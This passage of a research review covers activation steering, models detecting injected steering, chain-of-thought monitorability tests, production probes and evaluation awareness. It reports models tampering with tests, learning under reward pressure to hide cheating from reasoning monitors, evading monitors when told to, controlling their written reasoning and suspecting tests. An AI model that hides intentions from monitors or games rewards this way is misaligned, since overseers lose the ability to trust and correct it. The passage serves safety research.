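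Most of the error seems to come from the probes. When the researchers steered the model and gave the probes the actual change in activations instead of the map's estimate, the correlations improved only for Gemma-3-12B.

### The curve of effect against side effect

Any steering method can have few side effects if it is weak enough, so a fair comparison must also measure the intended effect. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) plots the two against each other for 23 methods on the Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B chat models. The intended effect is how clearly a response expresses a chosen concept, scored from 0 to 2. The side effect is the average drop across eleven measures, each scaled by its range. These measures include fluency, relevance to the instruction, general knowledge, mathematics, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks. Each method produces a curve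 as its strength increases, and side effects generally grow along it.

Activation methods could express the concept more strongly than a prompt written by a language model, but only with larger side effects, so prompting had the better balance. A-PSR, which learns a direction and adjusts its strength at each token, raised concept expression by 1.20 points in the smaller model and 1.30 in the larger. Its average side effects were 0.11 and 0.12 of the range, respectively.

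An average over eleven measures can hide a large drop in one of them. The next table shows results from a test of Gemma-2-2B in English and four other languages, with English first in each cell. The three measures in the table each use a scale from 0 to 2.

| Method | Gain in concept expression | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
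| A-PSR | 1.31 / 1.34 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 |

In English, A-PSR reduces relevance by about a quarter of the scale, more than twice its average side effect. The difference-of-means vector, the kind most of the reasoning studies use, did worst in this comparison. It had about a third of the prompt's effect and much larger side effects, which more than doubled in the other languages. The vectors' training data may therefore matter as much as their strength, and a vector made from mathematics problems may have larger side effects on other tasks.

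The result may not carry over to steering how a model reasons. It is easy to prompt a model to express a concept, but Zhuang and colleagues' prompt for less reflection did worse than SEAL's vector. They didn't measure side effects on other behaviours, so we don't know whether the prompt or the vector had the better trade-off.

Weak steering sometimes improved scores on unrelated measures. Reversing the vector removed these gains or turned them into losses, so they depended on the vector's direction and weren't a general effect of small disturbances. A reasoning vector might likewise improve accuracy through an unrelated change instead of better reasoning, and researchers would need to measure both to find out.

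### Choosing the least damaging edit

Instead of measuring the damage afterwards, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, choose the edit that should cause the least. Their method, COAST, starts from an activation h and a target direction d, both scaled to length 1, and looks for a new activation x. If f is the direction of some other feature, steering changes the activation's alignment with it by fᵀ(x − h). COAST minimises the average square of this change:

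$$\min_x\,(x-h)^\top \Sigma\,(x-h) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert x\rVert = 1,\;\; d^\top x = \alpha$$

In principle, Σ is the average of ffᵀ over all the other features. Nobody can list those, so the researchers use the average of hhᵀ over activations from ordinary text. This penalizes changes more in directions where activations are normally large. The constraints keep the activation's length the same and fix its cosine similarity with the target at α, which sets the strength of steering.

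On a globe with d at the north pole, the constraints require x to lie on the surface at a particular latitude. An existing method, Slerp, moves the activation due north until it reaches that latitude. COAST starts from that point and moves along the latitude in small steps, each of which lowers the penalty. If the penalty is the same for all directions, the Slerp point is already the best one.

For example, take h = (0.6, 0.8, 0), with north as the third coordinate and α = 0.6. Slerp gives (0.48, 0.64, 0.6). If a squared change in the first coordinate counts nine times as much as one in the second, those two coordinates contribute 9 × 0.12² + 0.16² ≈ 0.155. Moving along the latitude to about (0.57, 0.56, 0.6) lowers this to 9 × 0.03² + 0.24² ≈ 0.066. The third coordinate contributes the same amount at both points.

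The researchers tested COAST by steering four chat models to comply with harmful requests, and measured the models' accuracy on 100-question versions of six benchmarks. At the same rate of compliance, models steered with COAST were up to 20% more accurate than models steered by adding a vector. But most of that advantage comes from keeping the activation's length fixed, which Slerp also does. Averaged over all strengths, the difference in accuracy between COAST and Slerp ranged from −0.25 to +0.33 percentage points across the four models. In three of them, COAST produced more compliance than Slerp, by 0.2 to 2.1 points.

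GSM8K was the only benchmark on which COAST beat Slerp in every model, by 0.3 to 2.3 points. It depends on step-by-step working more than the other five benchmarks do, so protecting other features may matter more when a model has to calculate. With only 100 questions, however, a two-point gain is a difference of two questions, although averaging over many steering strengths makes the figure somewhat steadier.

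Nguyen and colleagues also report that their damage measure predicts accuracy, with correlations below −0.9 on every benchmark for one model. Those correlations compare different steering strengths, and stronger steering increases almost any measure of change, so the plain distance between x and h might have predicted accuracy just as well.

### Steering towards states of good reasoning

In *GeoSteer*, Kazama, Shirafuji and Saito (2026) try to move a model's activations towards those that occur in good reasoning. A larger model, gpt-oss-20b, wrote good and flawed solutions to GSM8K problems and scored the reasoning from 0 to 1 after each step. The researchers ran these solutions through the smaller model they wanted to steer and saved its activation at the end of each step. They trained an encoder to compress each activation h into a short vector z, and a second network R to predict the score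 from z.

During reasoning, they calculate which small change in h would raise the predicted score fastest, and take a step of length β in that direction:

$$h' = h + \beta\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert}, \qquad g = \nabla_h R\big(z(h)\big)$$

Unlike a fixed steering vector, the direction depends on the current activation. But the formula doesn't keep h′ close to activations the model would naturally produce, and a large β can move it well outside the range on which the encoder and R were trained.

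The effect of steering on GSM8K accuracy varied with model size across four Qwen3 models. Accuracy rose from 82.3% to 84.9% in the 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 90.7% to 91.4% in the 8-billion one. The 4-billion model didn't improve at any steering strength. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, fell from 60.0% to 28.7% at the highest strength.

The paper reports average gains of 0.9 points in accuracy and 4.5 points in reasoning quality. These averages probably overstate what a user would get, because they seem to use the best steering strength for each model, chosen on the test questions. The average accuracy gain also seems to rely on a baseline of 90.2% for the largest model, a figure that appears at only one strength. The baseline is 90.7% at all the others.

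The quality score also depends on accuracy, because GPT-4o compared steered and unsteered responses under instructions to prefer the one with the correct answer. The predicted scores were similar for correct and incorrect solutions, so the method may favour reasoning that looks coherent over reasoning that is right. This fits Nwadike and colleagues' difficulty in finding a direction that improves correctness.

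### Missing tests on long chains of thought

None of these four studies tested long chains of thought. GeoSteer's models wrote their reasoning in a separate block before answering, but the published example is only a few sentences long. The other three used ordinary chat models, and their closest test of reasoning was mathematics problems such as those in GSM8K and MATH.

We therefore don't know whether side effects grow over thousands of steered tokens, or whether the model corrects some of them along the way. We also can't tell from these studies whether they appear in the reasoning, the final answer or both. A vector that suppresses checking, for example, might leave mathematics scores unchanged but make a model less likely to notice halfway through its reasoning that a request is harmful. Researchers could test this by applying Ong and colleagues' procedure to a backtracking vector and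 scoring the reasoning and the answer separately.

### Asking a model whether its activations have changed

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Claude models can report a change in their own activations. Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" and would do so in half of the trials, then asked whether it detected one. The injected vector was the activation for a word such as "dust" minus the average activation for other words. Lindsey added it from just before the question until the end of the response.

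A response counted as a success only if the model first reported detecting something and then named the concept. If the word had come first, the model could have inferred the injection from its own text. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials when the injection was about two-thirds of the way through the layers. Strengths 2 and 4 worked best. Weaker injections usually went undetected, and stronger ones made the model ramble about the concept or write garbled text. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models never claimed to detect one.

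When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining injection in the prompt, injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 responses suggested awareness of the injected concept. Researchers who steer reasoning don't normally tell the model, so the 20% detection rate Lindsey found with the explanation is probably too high an estimate for their experiments.

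Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the test with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B (with thinking mode off) and Llama 3.1 405B. Both models detected injections much more often than they could name the concept. Of Qwen's wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is, and that they name the right concept mostly because steering makes them more likely to say it.

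As evidence for this, they replaced the model's "Ok" before the question with the name of the injected concept. With this change, Qwen's rate of correct naming rose by up to 17.7 percentage points, but its detection rate rose by at most 11.4 points.

Some of the detections are probably false positives. At many layers, Qwen also answered yes when asked whether another model had received an injection. Even at one of the better layers, it answered yes 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands. It answered yes more often when asked about injected thoughts, so a bias toward yes doesn't explain the whole effect. The published rates also leave out incoherent answers, which were common at some layers and injection strengths.

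Models may also have more information about an injection than they report. In trials where Qwen and Llama denied an injection, the logit lens often showed the odds of "yes" rising to 10 to 1,000 times their normal value in the middle layers, then falling in the late layers.

### Training a model to detect steering

Training can make models much more reliable at detecting steering. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven models to detect steering vectors for 500 concepts, then tested them on 121 new concepts. They added each vector at the last token of the prompt, about two-thirds of the way through the layers. The detection rate of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, rose from 5.8% to 94.8%, though the model was asked about an injection and not about a problem it was working on.

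*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) treats this as support for its finding that models can detect more than they normally report. The steering strengths in the table aren't comparable between studies because they multiply vectors of different lengths.

| Study and model | Strength | Detects an injection | Also names the concept | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | 2 to 4 | Not counted separately | About 20% | 0 of 100 |
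| Lederman and Mahowald, Qwen3-235B | 3.5 to 6 | 3.6–53.9%, depending on layer | 1.3–13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Lederman and Mahowald, Llama 3.1 405B | 7 to 10 | 4.3–31.7%, depending on layer | 0.7–12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Rivera and Africa, Qwen2.5-32B after training | 0.5 to 16 in training | 95.5% | 71.2% | 0% |
| Rivera and Africa, QwQ-32B after training | 0.5 to 16 in training | 94.8% | 70.8% | 0% |

Lindsey's 20% should be compared with the rates for naming the concept, because his test required the model to both detect the steering and name the concept. The zero false-positive rates are also uncertain because there were few unsteered trials. With 0 false positives in 30 trials, the true rate could still be nearly 10%.

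The trained Gemma 2 9B model detected almost no injections below strength 1, but more than 90% by strength 2. It usually detected vectors made by other methods if their cosine similarity to the training vectors was about 0.7 or more, but hardly ever if it was below 0.3. A vector for backtracking may be quite different from one for "London", so a model trained this way could easily miss it.

Detection didn't help the models resist steering. Rivera and Africa steered five models towards wrong answers to factual questions, and the versions trained to detect steering gave the intended wrong answer 4 to 25 percentage points more often than the originals. One reason is that strong steering made the original models incoherent, while the trained ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. Training also reduced general ability. Gemma's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 82.8% to 13.0%, so its weaker resistance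 may not be due to detection. Wang and colleagues edited text instead, and also found that detection and resistance didn't necessarily go together.

### Recovering while the steering continues

A model can also resist steering without being asked about it. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five chat models to explain everyday and technical topics while steering every generated token towards something unrelated. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B began explaining probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a better explanation while the steering was still on.

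Llama-3.3-70B restarted like this in 7.4% of steered responses, and in 3.8% the new attempt was better than the first. The four smaller models restarted successfully in less than 1% of responses. Without steering, no restarts occurred in 7,892 trials. Restarts were most common at intermediate strengths, where the response went off topic but the model could still write coherently. Telling the model to get back on track if it noticed it was off topic raised the rate of successful restarts to 14.8%.

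The model seems to notice that it has gone off topic mostly by reading its own text. An unsteered model given the start of an off-topic response corrected itself in 7 to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2 to 3% for the steered model, so steering makes a correction less likely once the off-topic text is there. But the text explains only about half of how well the model stays on topic after a restart. Under the same steering, the model's own corrected text led to 2.1 times as much improvement as an on-topic passage of the same length that the researchers supplied.

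They also found 26 sparse-autoencoder features whose activity differed between on-topic and off-topic responses. Setting these features to zero reduced restarts by 25%, while removing random features didn't. So the 26 features contribute to restarts, but most restarts happen without them.

Reasoning models might resist steering more often, because they already write "Wait" and reconsider in normal use. That habit makes resistance harder to measure. Llama-3.3-70B never restarted without steering, so a restart clearly points to steering, but a reasoning model's restart could be ordinary checking. Comparing steered and unsteered rollouts from the same point would show how many restarts steering causes. The comparison should include vectors that don't affect checking, because a vector that reduces checking may also suppress the restarts.

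## What is known from deployed models

Most of the experiments described so far used open models, because reading or changing activations requires a model's weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their leading models private, and outsiders often see only a summary of the reasoning. Most of what is known about reading and steering these models therefore comes from the developers, though outside groups with temporary access have checked some of it.

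### OpenAI's monitorability tests

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 evaluations of how well a monitor can predict a property of a model's behaviour from what it is allowed to read. This property, monitorability, is different from faithfulness. A chain of thought can omit much of what produced the answer and still be monitorable, as long as it reveals what the monitor is looking for. The full paper, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, *Monitoring Monitorability*, describes three kinds of test:

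- Intervention tests change the prompt, for example by adding a hint. The monitor has to judge whether the change influenced the answer.
- Process tests use problems with only a few possible routes to the solution. If every route needs a particular theorem and the model answers correctly, the monitor should find that theorem in the reasoning.
- Outcome-property tests use behaviour that a grader can label reliably. In one, the coding task is impossible, so a model that passes the tests must have tampered with them.

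The score is g-mean² (true positive rate times true negative rate), which Ivanova and colleagues also used. Guan and colleagues chose it because models misbehave at different rates, and F1 depends on that rate. A monitor that correctly classifies 99% of positive cases and 99% of negative cases always has a g-mean² of 0.98, but its F1 is 0.99 if half the cases are positive and only 0.66 if 1% are.

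Intervention tests are also limited because nobody can observe what the model would have answered in the same run without the hint. Suppose 30% of answers are B without the hint and 70% are B with it. Of 100 hinted runs, the hint must have caused at least 40 of the B answers, but it could have caused all 70 if it also turned the other 30 runs away from B. A monitor that correctly flags 40 might have found every case or only 57% of them. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) accounts for this with both a lower and an upper bound in its score.

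Researchers can also overestimate a hint's effect if they keep only the prompts on which it seemed to work and then score the same responses, because this favours prompts where chance exaggerated the effect. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which applies OpenAI's public tests to another model, avoids this by separating the filtering from the scoring.

### Longer reasoning and more training

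OpenAI found that most frontier reasoning models were fairly monitorable, and more so when they reasoned for longer. A monitor that read only the chain of thought did much better than one that read only the actions and final answers. The main exception was Scruples, a test of whether a model changes its moral judgements to please the user, where monitorability was very low.

In two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs, monitorability rose in the first steps and then changed little, though OpenAI notes that these are only two data points. To check that their monitorability tests could detect a decline, Guan and colleagues also trained models with rewards that put direct pressure on the chain of thought, and the tests did detect one.

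Model size also affected how easy models were to monitor. OpenAI trained models spanning a hundredfold range of pretraining compute and compared them at equal ability. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could often match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. However, the smaller model used more compute or was slightly less capable, a tradeoff OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. OpenAI trained each size only once, so some of the differences could be due to chance variation between training runs.

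Monitors also did better when researchers asked the model a follow-up question, such as whether it had used the hint. The question comes after the answer, so it doesn't disturb the original reasoning. Most of the benefit came from the chain of thought the model wrote before replying to the follow-up, which contained more useful information than the reply to the user.

Google DeepMind's measure uses a language model to rate whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it contains everything needed to reach the answer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) reports high ratings for several frontier models and describes the measure as a complement to tests on deliberately evasive models. The measure can't detect an influence like the professor's hint if the written argument is complete without the hint.

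### How well models control their written reasoning

A monitor is less useful if the model can shape its reasoning to suit the monitor. Researchers test this ability by telling a model to reason in a certain way, for instance in capital letters or without a certain word, and checking whether its chain of thought complies. Earlier models mostly failed, and OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presents this failure as a safety advantage.

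*The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) found that much of the failure happens at the first word. Without instructions, Qwen3-32B gave "Okay" a probability of 99.89% at the start of its reasoning, and OLMo-3.1-32B gave it 99.52%. Instructions about how to reason made suitable openings more likely, but their total probability stayed below 0.25%.

The researchers then banned "Okay" and "Alright" as the first token and did not change the rest of the generation process. The table shows average compliance with eight kinds of instruction, on a scale from 0 to 1.

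| Condition | Qwen3-32B | OLMo-3.1-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 0.078 | 0.029 |
| First-token ban | 0.254 | 0.225 |
| First-token ban and an example in the prompt | 0.490 | 0.374 |

Prefilling even one suitable token also helped considerably. Both interventions mainly improved compliance with instructions to add something, such as sentence numbers, or to change the style, and had comparatively little effect on compliance with instructions to omit a given word. A low average score may therefore show only that a model has a fixed way of starting, and the model could still alter what it discloses later.

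Controllability also doesn't reliably predict monitorability. Van Deventer and colleagues compared the two across twelve models, measuring monitorability with six of OpenAI's tests. On a physics process test, models that were better at adding text or changing style tended to be more monitorable, with rank correlations of 0.29 to 0.74. The correlation was −0.55 for omitting a word and −0.37 for avoiding the first person. With twelve models, a correlation has to reach about 0.59 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level, so neither negative correlation is significant. Most models also scored near the maximum on this test, which makes their ranking unreliable.

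### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stated that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that monitors that read only the chain of thought and monitors that read everything both did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning. Monitors that saw only actions and answers did better on Astra, partly because in two tests that included a hint, its final answers mentioned the hint more often.

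Most of the decline came from shorter, sometimes empty, reasoning. When OpenAI compared chains of thought of similar, longer length, the gap largely closed in several tests but remained in two. One of those two tests adds a patient's opinion to a health question. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification, much like the nudged reasoning that Macar and colleagues describe.

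Some detailed comparisons rest on very little data. OpenAI reports a result for an outcome test if it has at least three positive cases, and with three cases the true positive rate can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. When its researchers read individual transcripts, they attributed some differences in both directions to mistakes by the monitor or grader. The overall decline is more reliable than any one test result.

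The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests of two abilities that could make monitoring harder.

| Test | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows instructions about its reasoning, at 750 to 1,250 tokens | OpenAI | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Follows instructions about its reasoning | UK AISI | 48% | 93% |
| Mathematics time horizon without a chain of thought | UK AISI | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

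The two control tests found different levels of control, but both showed an increase. OpenAI found the increase for all eight types of instruction it tested, including instructions to avoid certain words. Changing the first token did little to help Van Deventer and colleagues' models avoid words, so a less rigid opening probably doesn't explain all of Astra's improvement.

The last row gives the difficulty of problems a model solves half the time when it has to answer immediately. The harder the problems it can solve this way, the less it needs to write down. UK AISI warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result. UK AISI also ran out of time for tests in which Astra acts as an agent, and makes no claim about Astra's overall monitorability.

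OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when instructed to. OpenAI says it released Astra despite the decline because it considers the model better aligned than Sol.

The cause of Astra's increased control over its reasoning is still unknown. OpenAI says the control grew especially during reinforcement learning, and is fairly confident that graders reading the chain of thought did not contribute significantly. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass activations through the same layers repeatedly and so allow more computation between written tokens. OpenAI is quite confident that changes in architecture don't account for the increase in control. Outsiders can't test either of OpenAI's claims without the weights and training records. The safety researchers Fortune spoke to were mainly worried that other companies would take looping further,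 until a model's reasoning could no longer be read at all.

### When rewards depend on the reading

In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores each response, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI's practice is to hide the chain of thought from these graders. A grader that read it would not alter the response being graded, but training on the resulting score would change the model and therefore its later responses.

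The standard formula for the training update shows why. For a prompt x, chain of thought c, answer a and reward R, the average update to the model π is

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\big[R\,\big(\nabla \log \pi(c \mid x) + \nabla \log \pi(a \mid x, c)\big)\big]$$

The first term means that training always changes the chain of thought. If R depends only on the answer, the update favours reasoning that leads to good answers. If R also depends on c, it can favour one chain of thought over another even when both lead to the same action.

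Suppose a model tampers with the tests in 100 coding tasks, and its reasoning mentions this in 80 of them. A grader that reads the reasoning gives those 80 responses a score of 0 and the other 20 a score of 1. The average is 0.2, so the responses that don't mention the tampering score 0.8 above average, and the rest score 0.2 below. Training then makes the model less likely to mention the tampering but has no effect on the tampering itself, because the model tampered in every response.

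*CoT Monitoring*, a March 2025 paper from OpenAI, reported that including a monitor's verdict in the reward made agents more capable and better aligned after a small amount of training. With more training, the agents kept cheating but stopped revealing it in their reasoning. A probe could have the same problem. Copying activations for a probe to read doesn't disturb a run, but if the reward depends on the probe's output, training may favour activations that the probe scores as harmless, whatever the model does.

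This is also why unrewarded reasoning is useful to a monitor. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that it may contain things the model learned in training to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to misbehave.

Developers have accidentally broken the rule against grading the chain of thought. OpenAI discovered that graders had seen it during part of the training of several models, including 1.5% of the affected GPT-5.4 Thinking training, but concluded that this was unlikely to have reduced monitorability much. Redwood Research mostly agrees in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, and says the evidence removed about 80% of the concern raised by the discovery. It also says that Anthropic exposed the chain of thought in 8% of training episodes for three models.

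OpenAI reported that access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and that monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected training. Redwood accepts that this rules out a large effect but not a narrow one. If a model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected responses and lost reward only there, it might learn to stop mentioning it while its monitorability score stayed the same. This would affect about 1.5 responses in 100,000 (the review puts it ten times higher), but Redwood notes that even a tiny share of a very large run can be a lot of training. OpenAI keeps the size of its runs secret, so outsiders can't work out how much pressure there was.

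Hiding the reasoning from graders doesn't remove indirect pressure on it. Length limits reward a model for writing less, and training on answers can change the style of the reasoning. A model trained on an earlier model's outputs can also inherit that model's habits.

### Probes in a released product

Google DeepMind uses activation probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) read the user's prompt, not the model's reasoning. They therefore show what running a probe requires in practice, but not whether a probe can follow a chain of thought.

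Long prompts were the main technical problem, because a probe that averages its scores over tokens can miss a short harmful passage in a long document. Their MultiMax probe uses the highest score from any token, much like Chrabąszcz and colleagues' max-pooled probes. If one token scores 10 and 999 others score 0, the average is 0.01 but the maximum is still 10.

The best probes were about as accurate as prompting Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify the prompt, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. The researchers also tested a combined system that used the probe for clear cases and Flash for uncertain ones. It did better than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, which implies that Flash processed only about 2% of the material. Sending 8% of cases to Flash lowered the error further, though the margins of error were wide. The probes did not significantly reduce the success of attackers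 who adapted their prompts to get past them.

These are the developer's results on its own model. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), an academic test on open models, supports the claim of low overhead. Copying activations from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model added no measurable delay for single requests and 0.067% for batches of eight, not counting the probe itself.

False alarms were harder to control. The researchers set thresholds so that, with 95% confidence, at most 10% of harmless cases would trigger an alarm. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, 18.7% did. The researchers set no threshold for one dataset because it had only 23 independent harmless cases to base it on. Even if none of the 23 had triggered an alarm, the true rate could have been as high as 12%.

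### Awareness of being tested

Developers also read the chain of thought to check whether a model suspects it is being tested. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed this suspicion in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Astra had 53% fewer serious violations than Sol overall. The reduction was similar, at about 57%, after excluding tasks where either model voiced suspicion, so voiced suspicion doesn't explain Astra's better behaviour, although suspicion that the model didn't write down still could.

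Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, had three days with Astra and could see its reasoning for two of them. At the second-highest reasoning setting, Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. A comparison with Sol would have been more useful, but Apollo had no access to Sol's reasoning. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

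A developer could use steering to test whether a model has detected an evaluation without mentioning it in its text. The developer would find the direction in the model's activations that represents "this is a test", subtract it during the evaluation, and see whether the model behaved worse. The developer would also have to steer with unrelated vectors of the same size to rule out general side effects. Outside evaluators could repeat the experiment only if the developer gave them access to activations as well as text.
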